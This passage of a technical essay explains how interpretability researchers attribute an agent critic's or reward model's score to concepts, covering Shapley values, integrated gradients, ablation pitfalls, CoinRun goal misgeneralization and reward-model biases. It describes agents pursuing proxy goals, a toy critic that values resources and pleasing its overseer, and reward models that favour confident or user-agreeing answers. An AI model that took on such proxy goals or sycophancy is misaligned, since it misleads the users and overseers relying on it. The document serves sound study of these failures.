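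Hilton's agent received one 64 × 64 colour image at a time and had no memory. A single network produced both the action probabilities and the critic's score. Since the coin always brings the same reward, the score is roughly the probability that the agent will finish the level, reduced by 0.1% for each time step it still needs.

### Plain gradients and integrated gradients

A gradient measures how fast a score changes when one input changes slightly and the rest stay fixed. To calculate it for the critic 4T + 2O + 6TR, we have to let each concept take any value between 0 and 1. At the full plan, the slope is 4 + 6R = 10 for T, 2 for O and 6T = 6 for R. These are the same figures we got by removing each concept, and they add up to 18, not the plan's score of 12.

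The gradient can also miss an input completely. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a score that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so x gets no credit, even though the score would be 0 if x were 0. A critic's output often flattens like this when the predicted chance of success is close to 1.

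Their solution, integrated gradients, averages the slope along a straight path from a baseline b to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average of ∂V/∂xᵢ at the points b + α(x − b), with α running from 0 to 1

The shares always add up to V(x) − V(b). If the baseline is the empty plan, all three concepts equal α at each point on the path to the full plan. The slope for T is then 4 + 6α, which averages 7, and the slope for R is 6α, which averages 3. These averages, along with 2 for O, are the Shapley values. The two methods agree for any critic built only from products of different concepts, because both divide each product equally among its concepts.

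A second critic, 4T + 2O + 6TR², gives all eight on/off plans the same scores as the first, because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1.

| Method | T, O, R in 4T + 2O + 6TR | T, O, R in 4T + 2O + 6TR² |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 7, 2, 3 | 7, 2, 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 7, 2, 3 | 6, 2, 4 |
| Gradient at the full plan | 10, 2, 6 | 10, 2, 12 |

Shapley values use only the eight scores, so they must be the same for both critics. The other two methods also depend on the critics' outputs for inputs between 0 and 1. Whether that difference matters depends on what R stands for. If R is an amount of resources, a plan that finishes the task with half of them scores 7 with the first critic and 5.5 with the second. An agent with a rival plan worth 6 would reject the rival under the first critic and choose it under the second, so the critics value resources differently.

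If resources can only be present or absent, the two critics will agree on the score of every plan. The 3 and the 4 then reflect how each formula handles intermediate amounts, which the agent never encounters. Whatever R stands for, the gradient of 12 is the rate at which the score would change if the agent had slightly more or less of the resources. It is not the value of having them, since losing all of them lowers the score by 6 points with either critic.

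Integrated gradients and Shapley values can divide credit differently even when intermediate amounts are meaningful. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a score equal to the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of 0 for both and actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the smaller input, because the score equals that input along the whole path. Shapley values give each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective". They also argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its kind to satisfy certain axioms, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that others have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and offer more careful claims.

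### Good news and bad news

Hilton and colleagues applied integrated gradients to the third of the network's five convolutional layers. This layer represents the image as a grid with 32 numbers, called channels, at each position. They used zero activity as the baseline, so the shares of all the activations should add up to the critic's score minus the score it would give if those activations were all zero.

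In practice they averaged the slope at only ten evenly spaced points, from α = 0.1 to α = 1. For 4T + 2O + 6TR, this would give 7.3, 2 and 3.3, which add up to 12.6 instead of 12. Sundararajan and colleagues used between 20 and 300 evaluations, which reduces the error.

A list of shares for every channel at every position is still unreadable, so Hilton and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorization to find a small number of channel combinations that could approximately reproduce the attributions from a few thousand images. Grouping by attribution worked better than grouping by activity, because it favours features that matter to the score as well as features that respond strongly. Most of the combinations were close to single channels. They named each combination by looking at the pieces of images where it responded most, such as coins, buzzsaws or enemies moving left.

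The display places two pictures beside the game image, each using a different colour for each feature. One shows positive attribution, or "good news", and the other negative attribution, or "bad news". Coins were usually good news and enemies bad news. The display also helped explain mistakes. At one point the critic's score jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, looked like a coin. At another point it fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the agent's own crouching figure for a buzzsaw.

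The signs of the attributions did not always make sense. In one image, the buzzsaw feature had a positive attribution at one position and a negative attribution at the next. Hilton and colleagues guess that this happens because some things nearly always occur together. For example, every level ends with both a coin and a long wall. If the score should rise by 2 points when the end comes into view, the value function could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, and predict equally well.

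### Blinding the agent to one obstacle

To check that the features did what the display suggested, Hilton and colleagues changed the weights of the next layer so that it ignored one combination of channels and received everything else as before. They did this for the buzzsaw feature in one network and for the feature for enemies moving left in another, then ran each network on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels each agent failed, by what killed it.

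| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Blind to buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Blind to enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

Deaths from buzzsaws rose about 34-fold after the first edit, while the other figures hardly changed. The second edit also increased deaths from enemies moving right, perhaps because enemies can turn around. These results are good evidence that the agent uses these features to avoid these obstacles.

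The edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. When Hilton and colleagues instead made the buzzsaws invisible and left the network unchanged, the agent hit one in 32.20% of levels. The edit had produced about 39% of the increase in collisions that full blindness would. Repeated editing raised this to around 50% before it began to damage the agent's other abilities, so the network must have had other ways to detect buzzsaws. An investigator who took the feature's attribution as the critic's whole response to buzzsaws would have underestimated that response.

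The test also did not check the sizes of the attributions, since deaths depend on the agent's actions, while the attributions divided the critic's score. A closer check would measure how much the score falls when a feature is removed from the network's computation. Even then, the fall might not match the feature's share if the feature interacts with others.

### The diversity hypothesis

Hilton and colleagues found clear features only in that one layer, which detects objects. CoinRun's generated levels also differ mainly in how their objects are arranged, while the objects' appearance and the game's rules hardly vary. They therefore proposed the diversity hypothesis: a network tends to develop interpretable features at a given level of abstraction if and only if its training is diverse enough at that level. A network trained on little variety can memorise its training data, so it doesn't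 need features that work in new situations.

They tested this by training agents on different numbers of levels. Two researchers then judged what percentage of each agent's features were interpretable, without being told how many levels it had trained on. The numbers are averages over two agents of each kind, and the last column is also averaged over both researchers.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
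|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% |

The trend is large, but the judgements were rough. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher called 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The researchers could also sometimes guess the number of levels from the display, and they stopped once they thought the trend was clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

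### Moving the coin

In all of these levels, the coin was at the end. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a similar agent on such levels and then put the coin in random places (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). The agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), a post on the same project, reports that Hilton's published agent behaved the same way.

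Counting collected coins can hide this because the coin often lies on the agent's route. In *CoinRun* (2023), a retrained agent picked up the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The retrained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

Hilton's display correctly showed that the coin feature helped to raise the value function's output in levels where a coin also meant that the end of the level was near. It could not show how a coin would affect the output elsewhere, so it does not establish that the agent was pursuing coins themselves.

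When jbkjr and Langosco applied the same tools to levels with moved coins, the coin mostly lost its positive attribution, and no feature picked out only coins. In a reply, Hilton agreed that the agent was trying to reach the end of the level, but pointed out that the attribution result had more than one possible explanation. The coin feature might respond less to a coin in an unusual place, or the critic might give the feature less weight there. Because jbkjr and Langosco had chosen the features using the altered levels, they might also have missed a weak coin feature.

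Langosco and colleagues got a clearer answer by directly comparing their critic's scores on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The score was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. A map of plain gradients for the same critic highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, but didn't rule out that the coin mattered too. The signs on the map were so unreliable that buzzsaws sometimes appeared to be good, so they considered only the sizes of the gradients. Hilton's critic, a different network, did raise its score when it mistook a background shape for a coin.

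Even someone who understood the critic perfectly would have wrongly predicted what the agent did. Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The critic's score was highest just before the wall, but in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and passed through. The critic had learned to value something like being next to the wall, but the part of the network that chose actions had learned something like "move right".

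A little variety in training largely solves the problem. Goal generalisation improved greatly when the coin was in a random place in 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that placing the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to pursue it everywhere. In both cases, the coin was not always at the end of the level during training, which let the agent learn about the two separately.

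When training contains no exceptions, the result depends on which feature is easier for the network to learn and on what it learned before. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, matching colour rather than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents in another maze game to reach one coloured shape, or two in succession. They tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did.

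Brown and Young measured how much an agent valued a feature, such as redness, by scoring every object according to the agent's choices and averaging the scores of the red ones. Agents often kept values from the first stage of training through the second. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more, and the new feature beside it gained much less value, as the light did for Kamin's pretrained rats. They also built a simple model, partly inspired by the Rescorla–Wagner rule, that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. Researchers can use such a model to identify likely proxies, such as "end of the level", before looking inside the critic.

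### Larger agents

Since 2020, much of the work on agents has gone into finding better features. One popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at once. But *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that individual channels in an agent for a box-pushing game already contained every interpretable feature the autoencoders produced, and usually represented them more cleanly. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then found that, in some channels of a Sokoban agent, high activity at a square means the agent will later push a box there in a particular direction. An investigator can use such channels to read part of a plan before the agent carries it out.

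In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders on much larger networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They named a feature only if a concept from a fixed list, such as "gripper near the bowl", was true almost every time it was active, and they tested the names on new attempts. They also checked some features by forcing them to stay strongly active. For 12 of 14 motion concepts in one network, the arm's movement matched the feature's name in at most 25% of steps without this forcing and at least 92% with it.

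They then trained an alarm, a weighted sum of measurements of the named features, to recognise attempts that were going to fail. Its score s splits exactly:

s − s̄ = w₁(z₁ − z̄₁) + w₂(z₂ − z̄₂) + …

where each z is a measurement, each w is its weight and a bar marks a reference value. On one of the networks, the alarm gave a failing attempt a higher score than a successful one about 99% of the time. There are no interactions to divide because Ahmed and colleagues designed the alarm without any. The split therefore explains the alarm, and it says little about how the robot's own network combines the features. For critics that researchers didn't design to be additive, simple attributions can be misleading: Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, found that they did not predict which parts of two language-model reward models actually mattered.

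Checking attributions by switching features off is also harder in large agents. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) studied a Minecraft agent with 250 million parameters. In a recorded episode of 300 frames, they set 8,192 internal outputs to zero, one at a time, and measured the change in the probability that the agent would attack. Zeroing a single output had a noticeable effect only when the agent was uncertain, meaning that the probability was not close to 0% or 100%.

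In some of those frames, the agent attacked a villager in brown clothes standing under leaves as if he were a tree. In other tests it killed such a villager in about 30% of episodes. The agent was most certain about attacking in the frames where an investigator would most like to know why it attacked, and the deletions revealed nothing in those frames. This doesn't mean that no feature mattered, since something in the network produced the attack. Several parts may each have been enough to keep the probability high, in which case an investigator would have to delete them together.

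## Errors that arise when a concept is deleted from a plan

Deleting part of an agent's input and measuring the change in its score can understate what that part contributes. In the Minecraft agent, deletions had no visible effect in the frames where the agent was most confident about attacking. Deletion can also overstate a part's contribution, because it can leave the agent with an input unlike anything it was trained on, and the agent's response to that input may have little to do with how it normally works.

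### Blurred screens and edited games

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, trained agents on six Atari games. Each agent had an actor, which chose the actions, and a critic. To find out which parts of the screen mattered to the critic, they blurred one small patch at a time and calculated

S = ½ (V(original screen) − V(blurred screen))²

One saliency map colours the screen according to S, and there is a similar map for the actor. The maps use a blur because covering a patch with a grey square adds a new colour and new edges, which might, for example, make an image classifier more confident that it is looking at an elephant. S squares the change in the critic's score, which removes the sign, so a target that raises the score and a danger that lowers it can look the same.

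In their most convincing test, researchers trained agents to copy an expert player and added pixels at the top of the screen that revealed the expert's next move. Control agents saw random pixels there. Both played at or above human level, and nobody could tell them apart by watching. Saliency maps showed that the agents given the revealing pixels relied on them. Among 31 students, the share who judged the control agent's strategy more robust rose from 35.5% to 58.1% after they saw the maps.

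Greydanus and colleagues knew the right answer in that test, but they usually had to interpret the maps themselves. In Breakout, a player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Strong agents dig a tunnel at one side so the ball can bounce above the wall. The critic's map highlighted the bricks where the agent was digging, which suggested that the critic had learned the value of tunnels.

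Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) tested explanations of this kind in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. They used versions of Atari games in which they could change the game's state, such as the position of a brick, and then draw the resulting screen. If their own Breakout agent had learned to aim at tunnels, moving a tunnel sideways should have moved the highlighting with it. Instead, the highlighting on the tunnel grew weaker when they shifted the bricks left and stronger when they shifted them right. Reflecting the ball, paddle and bricks together didn't preserve the pattern either.

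Their second game was Amidar, which resembles Pac-Man. The maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's character, as if the agent used the score to find its way. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, reset it to 0 at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, or made it count down from 3,000. These edits reduced the agent's reward by differing amounts, but the highlighting hardly changed. Correlations between the change in reward and the change in highlighting ranged from 0.041 to 0.274. Moving enemies closer to the player or farther away also had almost no effect on the highlighting, although the maps had seemed to highlight nearby enemies more.

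Other researchers had rarely made such checks. Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims about agents based on saliency maps, only three of which came with further experimental evidence. They concluded that the maps are useful for suggesting explanations but can't confirm them. The maps remain popular. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts 32 works that use them.

Atrey and colleagues object that blurring and masking produce images the game could never draw, so the network's output for them may not be meaningful. Their own edits reduce this problem but don't remove it. A score that counts down from 3,000 never occurs in Amidar either, so the agent may have done worse because it used the score or because the unfamiliar numbers disrupted its play. Similarly, an agent that always digs on the left might recognise tunnels only there. It would then fail the test with the shifted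 bricks even if it aimed at the tunnel in every normal game.

Naderi and colleagues also edited the scene in their Crafter experiments, and some of their edits have the same weakness. When they put an inventory from late in an episode into an early scene, the inventory and the scene were each realistic, but the agent had probably rarely seen them together.

### A plan that never occurred in training

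The three-concept critic, 4T + 2O + 6TR, shows how large these errors can be. If no plan in training gained resources without finishing the task, training covered only six of the eight possible plans. It did not constrain the critic's scores for the other two, resources alone (R) and resources with a pleased overseer (O and R). The formula gives these plans 0 and 2, but a critic could give them other scores and fit the training plans equally well.

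| Score for R | Score for O and R | Shapley value of T | of O | of R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| −8 | −6 | 11 | 2 | −1 |
| 8 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 7 |

The three critics agree on every plan in their training data, including the full plan, which scores 12. But the Shapley value of resources is 3 for the first critic, −1 for the second and 7 for the third. In half of the possible orders, resources arrive after the task and add 6. In the other half, they arrive first and add c, the critic's score for resources without a task. Their Shapley value is therefore 3 + c/2, which can be any number, depending on how the critic scores the two unseen plans.

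Deleting a single concept from the full plan is safer, but only if training included the plan that remains. Deleting resources leaves a plan that finishes the task and pleases the overseer. This plan was in training, and all three critics score it at 6, so the drop is 6 for each. Deleting the task leaves one of the unseen plans, and the drop is 10, 18 or 2, depending on the critic.

If the second agent ever considers a plan that only gains resources, its critic will score the plan at −8, and the agent will probably reject it. However, the −8 is poor evidence that training taught the agent to dislike resources, because nothing in training fixed that number. Training the same critic again from a different random start might produce 8. An investigator should therefore use the score to predict how the agent would treat such a plan, but not to work out what the agent learned.

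Attribution methods routinely create unfamiliar states. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for programs that detect when an agent is in an unfamiliar situation, creates such states deliberately. One of its methods sets parts of the agent's state to zero, and another shuffles a measurement across time, so that each value is plausible by itself but no longer fits the others. Investigators use much the same methods to delete features. Beechey and colleagues note that earlier researchers who computed Shapley values for value functions used software that offered only independent averaging, which can also create unfamiliar states.

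Readers may not object to explanations that rely on impossible combinations of features. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) compared versions of Shapley values that fill in missing features differently. Analysts rated one version the clearest even though it draws every missing feature separately, which makes impossible combinations especially likely.

### Five ways to delete an activation

Investigators can't leave a concept out of the input if it exists only inside a network. Instead, they usually find the activity that represents the concept and replace that activity with something else.

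| Method | Replacement | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | Zero means that the concept is absent |
| Mean ablation | The average over some set of inputs | The average is neutral |
| Resample ablation | The activity on another input | The borrowed activity fits the rest of the network's state |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that does least damage to the network's performance | The least damaging constant is neutral |
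| Projection | The same activity with its component along one direction removed | The direction carries this concept and no other |

Suppose one unit in a critic has activity 5 when a plan gains resources and 3 when it doesn't, and the critic adds three times this activity to its score. Gaining resources is then worth 6 points. Setting the unit to zero lowers the score by 15, because zero is far below the unit's activity even in plans that don't gain resources. If half of all plans gain resources, the unit's mean activity is 4, and replacing the 5 with this mean lowers the score by only 3. Replacing the 5 with 3, the activity from a plan that doesn't gain resources, lowers the score by the correct amount, 6. Projecting out the unit's direction sets its activity to zero, so this also lowers the score by 15.

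*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero activity need not be neutral for a network. How much this matters depends on the network. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared how much zero and mean ablation lowered several language models' performance on grammar tests. In five model families, including Llama and Mistral, the two sets of results correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. The average activity in those models was almost exactly zero, so the two methods did nearly the same thing. In GPT-2, where the averages were often well away from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

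Mean ablation also did a lot of damage that had little to do with grammar. Replacing the units that seemed most important for grammar lowered performance by 7.88% on average, but replacing random units lowered it by 5.82%. Without that comparison, an investigator might have attributed the whole drop to the chosen units.

Different methods of disabling components agree better in other experiments. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), disabling five components of a Llama model cut its performance on school maths problems by 40.6% when their activity was replaced with zeros and by 36.3% when it was replaced with means. Disabling five random components cut performance by about 6%. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three methods on a larger model. All three identified the same specialised groups of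 neurons, but the size of the effect varied. For neurons that specialise in language, accuracy fell about three times as much when their activity was replaced with activity from a contrasting input as when it was replaced with means (19.6 against 6.2).

These experiments measured what language models could do, so knowing which components matter most may be enough for them. Dividing a critic's score requires knowing how much each component matters, and those amounts change the most between methods. The choice of attribution method can also depend on the deletion researchers use to check it. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) found that gradient-based methods that did well when the check used borrowed activity did much less well when it used zeros.

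*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposes replacing a component's value with the constant that gives the network the lowest average loss, a measure of how badly it performs its task. This method, optimal ablation, avoids guessing a neutral value and reduces damage caused only by an unusual replacement value. But zero and the mean are also constants, so optimal ablation can never show a larger loss than they do on the same data. It therefore tends to make a component look as unimportant as any constant can.

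Borrowed activity has the advantage of having really occurred, but it may not fit the activity around it. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a network's state consists of two numbers and always lies within a distance of 1 from the origin. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both normal. Taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the origin and so never occurs. Grant, Han and colleagues found that three common ways of editing real networks also push their activity outside its normal range, even when the edited network gives the expected answer.

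### Dormant pathways

An edit that works by accident can look successful because it gives the expected answer. Suppose a layer in a critic contains two numbers, a and b. The number a is 1 when a plan gains resources and 0 otherwise, but the rest of the critic doesn't use it. The critic adds 12b to the score, so changing b would change the score, but b is 0 in every normal plan.

An investigator now tests whether the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2 represents resources. The test takes a plan A that gains resources, with activity (1, 0), and a plan B that doesn't, with activity (0, 0). It gives B the amount of v that A has and leaves the rest of B's activity alone:

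new activity = B + (p_A − p_B)v

where p_A and p_B are the components of A and B along v. Here p_A is 1/√2 and p_B is 0, so the new activity is (½, ½) and the score rises by 12 × ½ = 6. The investigator seems to have found a direction that represents resources and is worth 6 points. In fact the critic ignores the half of the direction that responds to resources, and the half that affects the score never responds to anything.

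Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described this illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* and found it in a real language model. One direction in a layer seemed to record the positions of names in a sentence, although earlier work had shown that the layer contributed very little to the task. Copying the whole activity is a useful check for the illusion. In the critic above, giving B all of A's activity produces (1, 0) and doesn't change the score.

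Deletion can also hide a real effect by activating another pathway. Makelov and colleagues cite evidence that some normally inactive parts of a language model take over when an investigator disables another part. The disabled part may then look unimportant even though the model was using it.

The edit can go wrong even if its direction wasn't chosen to cause an error. Grant and colleagues constructed a tiny network that assigns an input to class A if any of three units is active. The third unit is inactive for every normal input. They then edited inputs from class B by adding the average difference between the two classes, a common way to change a concept. The network assigned one edited input to class A only because the edit had activated the third unit. In an extended version of the network, the same edit had the expected result in some contexts and produced a third class in others, so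 testing it in a few contexts might not reveal the problem.

Liu and Chen (2026, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*) measured how easily investigators could be fooled. They added hidden pathways to four language models and made sure the pathways were inactive on all their test sentences. They then used several editing methods to change each model's answer, for instance from "he" to "she" after "The king from Paris said that". They switched the hidden pathways off to find out which edits had depended on them.

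Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to find a direction that changes the answer as intended. On the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of its successful changes relied mainly on the hidden pathways, except when the changes kept every neuron within its normal range. Because the search optimizes only for the intended answer, it can find a direction that works for the wrong reason. An investigator who searched a critic for the direction that most raised its score for resources would run the same risk.

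Rejecting the edits that look least normal doesn't help much. On the pronoun task, the successful edits that depended on hidden pathways were usually closer to the model's normal activity than the genuine successes. A better test forces later neurons back into their normal ranges and checks whether the answer stays the same. This test worked well when a hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside those ranges, but was unreliable when only the combination of their values was abnormal.

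Liu and Chen also tried penalising the search for producing unusual activity later in the network. In GPT-2, this cut the share of successes that relied on the easily detected pathways from nearly all to under 5%, while lowering the success rate from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they barred the search from the directions that carried the real signal, almost all of its remaining successes used the easily detected pathways despite the penalty. A penalty on unusual activity can therefore steer a search towards a concept's real representation, but it is unreliable when the search doesn't cover that representation.

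It is unclear how often this happens in ordinary models. When Liu and Chen ran standard edits without planting any pathways, their test flagged at most 0.8% of successes. It flagged about 30% in one restricted search on a Qwen model, though they couldn't confirm that those were errors. The 0.8% figure is only partly reassuring, because the same test caught at most 2.6% of the planted pathways that kept every neuron within its normal range.

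### Retraining and realistic replacements

One way to avoid strange inputs is to train a new critic that never receives the concept. Beechey and colleagues explain that an early method of estimating Shapley values retrained the model for every group of features. For 20 concepts, that method would require over a million critics.

Even one retrained critic can give a misleading answer. Suppose the six training plans are equally common, and an investigator trains a second critic to reproduce the first one's scores without information about whether a plan finishes the task. In training, a plan with resources always finished the task, so the second critic can infer completion from resources. It still gives the full plan 12, so finishing the task seems to be worth nothing. A critic retrained without information about resources gives the full plan 9, the average of 6 and 12, so resources seem to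 be worth 3. These results show how much each concept helps to predict the score when the others are known, but not how the original critic uses it.

Another remedy is conditional averaging, which keeps the original critic but uses only realistic plans. Measured from the average score of 5.67, it gives the task 1.17 points, pleasing the overseer 1 and resources 4.17. Resources again get credit for accompanying a finished task. The arbitrary scores for unseen plans no longer affect the shares, but the shares are the same for all three critics in the earlier table, so they don't show how the critics differ.

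Averaging over data also makes a concept's share depend on largely unrelated plans. *VARSHAP* (2025) describes a case where changing data far from an input turned one feature's share at that input negative, although the model's behaviour near the input stayed the same.

A third option is for an investigator to ask an agent with a world model for a coherent plan that finishes the task with the computers it already has, instead of deleting "gains resources" and leaving the rest of the plan untouched. But other things may change too. If the new plan is slower and no longer pleases the overseer, the original three-concept critic scores it at 4, which is 8 points below the full plan. Only 6 of those points come from resources, and the other 2 come from the overseer's reaction. Atrey and colleagues call this kind of edit a "fat-hand" intervention, and researchers who rewrite a text to change one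 attribute have the same problem. The investigator can check the new plan only for concepts on the list, so changes in any others may go unnoticed.

The world model may also have learned from the same experience as the critic. If that experience included no plans that gained resources without finishing the task, the world model may add the task back to any such plan. Even if it produces a sensible plan to gain resources and do nothing else, the critic's score for that plan is still an extrapolation. Training the critic on a few such plans would give the score a basis, much as moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun's levels taught agents to distinguish the coin from the end of the level. But this training would also change the critic that the investigator set out to explain.

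## Which attributes raise a language-model reward model's score

Researchers studying reward models have developed a partial remedy for the unintended changes that occur when they rewrite text to change one attribute. A reward model is a network that reads a question and an answer and scores the answer as a whole. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person or an AI system picked the better of two answers, then use its scores as the reward for training a chatbot. It gives one score to a text that combines many attributes, though it doesn't forecast later reward as a critic does. Anyone can run published reward models on thousands of texts.

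Most reward models learn from a formula called the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that answer A beats answer B depends on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If answer A scores 2 points higher than answer B, A should be preferred 88% of the time. Training compares only answers to the same question, so adding 100 points to every answer to one question would not affect training.

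Developers want the score to reflect whether an answer is correct and useful. It may also reflect the answer's length, its confident tone, or how much it agrees with the user. A chatbot trained on a reward for agreement learns sycophancy, the closest present-day equivalent of concept O, "pleases the overseer", in the three-concept critic.

### Comparing long answers with short ones

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) point out in *RATE* that the difference between the average scores of long and short answers reflects not only length but also everything that tends to accompany it.

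In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six language models graded answers against a list of criteria. For every grader, longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, with median rank correlations between 0.60 and 0.74. But the answers came from six sources, three of which wrote about 230 characters per answer and three about 520, and the average scores of the two groups were almost the same, at 0.875 and 0.868. Within a question, an answer that covers more of the criteria is both longer and better, so a correlation of 0.7 can arise without any reward for length. Most reward models lack explicit criteria, so this result doesn't show that they ignore length.

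### Rewriting an answer twice

Reber and colleagues instead asked GPT-4o to lengthen or shorten an answer and change nothing else, but it usually changed other things too. In one example, the reward model ArmoRM gave a short, roughly typed list of the advantages of solid-state drives a score of 0.134. GPT-4o's longer version was also tidier, and it scored 0.174. When GPT-4o then shortened that version, the score fell only to 0.163. Both rewrites are tidy, so the difference between them, about 0.01, is a better estimate of the effect of length than the original rise of 0.04.

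To see why this works, suppose length adds a points and tidiness adds t.

| | Untidy short original | Untidy long original |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the original | 0 | a |
| Score after one rewrite | a + t | t |
| Score after two rewrites | t | a + t |
| Effect of length, original against first rewrite | a + t | a − t |
| Effect of length, first rewrite against second | a | a |

A single rewrite gives an error of +t for short originals and −t for long ones. These cancel only if the two groups are equally large and equally untidy. Rewriting twice removes the error from each group separately.

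Reber and colleagues print eight randomly chosen answers that GPT-4o rewrote twice to change their length. The average effect of length is 0.019 when each original is compared with its first rewrite, and 0.002 when the two rewrites are compared. Eight answers are too few for a reliable estimate, but the full results show a similar pattern. Across several reward models, the estimated effects of length, complexity and helpfulness were much larger with a simple comparison of averages than with the two-rewrite method. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artifact of the simple comparison.

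Reber and colleagues also tested the method on an attribute that should not affect the reward model's score, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One of these reviews scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, corrected the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote that version to start with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite therefore suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of 0. As the researchers put typos in more of the words, the estimates from the simple comparison and from one rewrite moved further from zero, but the estimate from two rewrites stayed close to it.

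Their proof that the method works relies on two assumptions. The first is that the unintended changes are the same in both directions. This seems to fail in another of their examples, where GPT-4o had to make an answer more negative. It changed a list of what a criminal justice degree is "able to" do into a list of what it is "unable to" do, and the score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. The second rewrite reversed the change, and the score rose to 0.109. The method would count the 0.070 gap between the two rewrites as a reward for positive sentiment, although the negative version also answers a different question.

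The second assumption is that the unintended changes don't interact with the other attributes. Suppose a reward model adds 2 points for length in tidy answers and nothing for length in untidy ones. Rewriting twice gives an estimate of 2 points even for an untidy answer, because it compares two tidy versions. The method therefore measures the effect of length in GPT-4o's prose. Interactions with attributes that rewriting doesn't change, such as the topic, don't cause an error, but averaging hides them.

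Reber and colleagues also report the effect separately for answers that originally had the attribute and answers that originally lacked it. The two effects can differ substantially, as they did when we removed resources from the full plan and added them to the empty one.

### Length, confidence and agreement

More recent tests suggest that greater length now sometimes raises an answer's score and sometimes lowers it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five open reward models, including the one that then led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They measured how often each model scored a correct answer to a school maths problem above an incorrect one. The correct answers averaged 171 words before padding and 477 after it, while the incorrect answers averaged 184.

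The oldest model, based on the DeBERTa network, did no better than chance with the short correct answers but usually chose the padded ones. Several newer models did worse with the padded answers, so a concise wrong answer could score higher than a long correct one. Their developers had selected the training data to remove a preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

All five models gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. Their accuracy in choosing the correct answer fell by an average of 22.6% when that answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged.

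To test agreement, Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model got right and added a suggested answer to the user's message. This table shows how often each model then scored the user's suggestion highest.

| Reward model | Wrong suggestion | Correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
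| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

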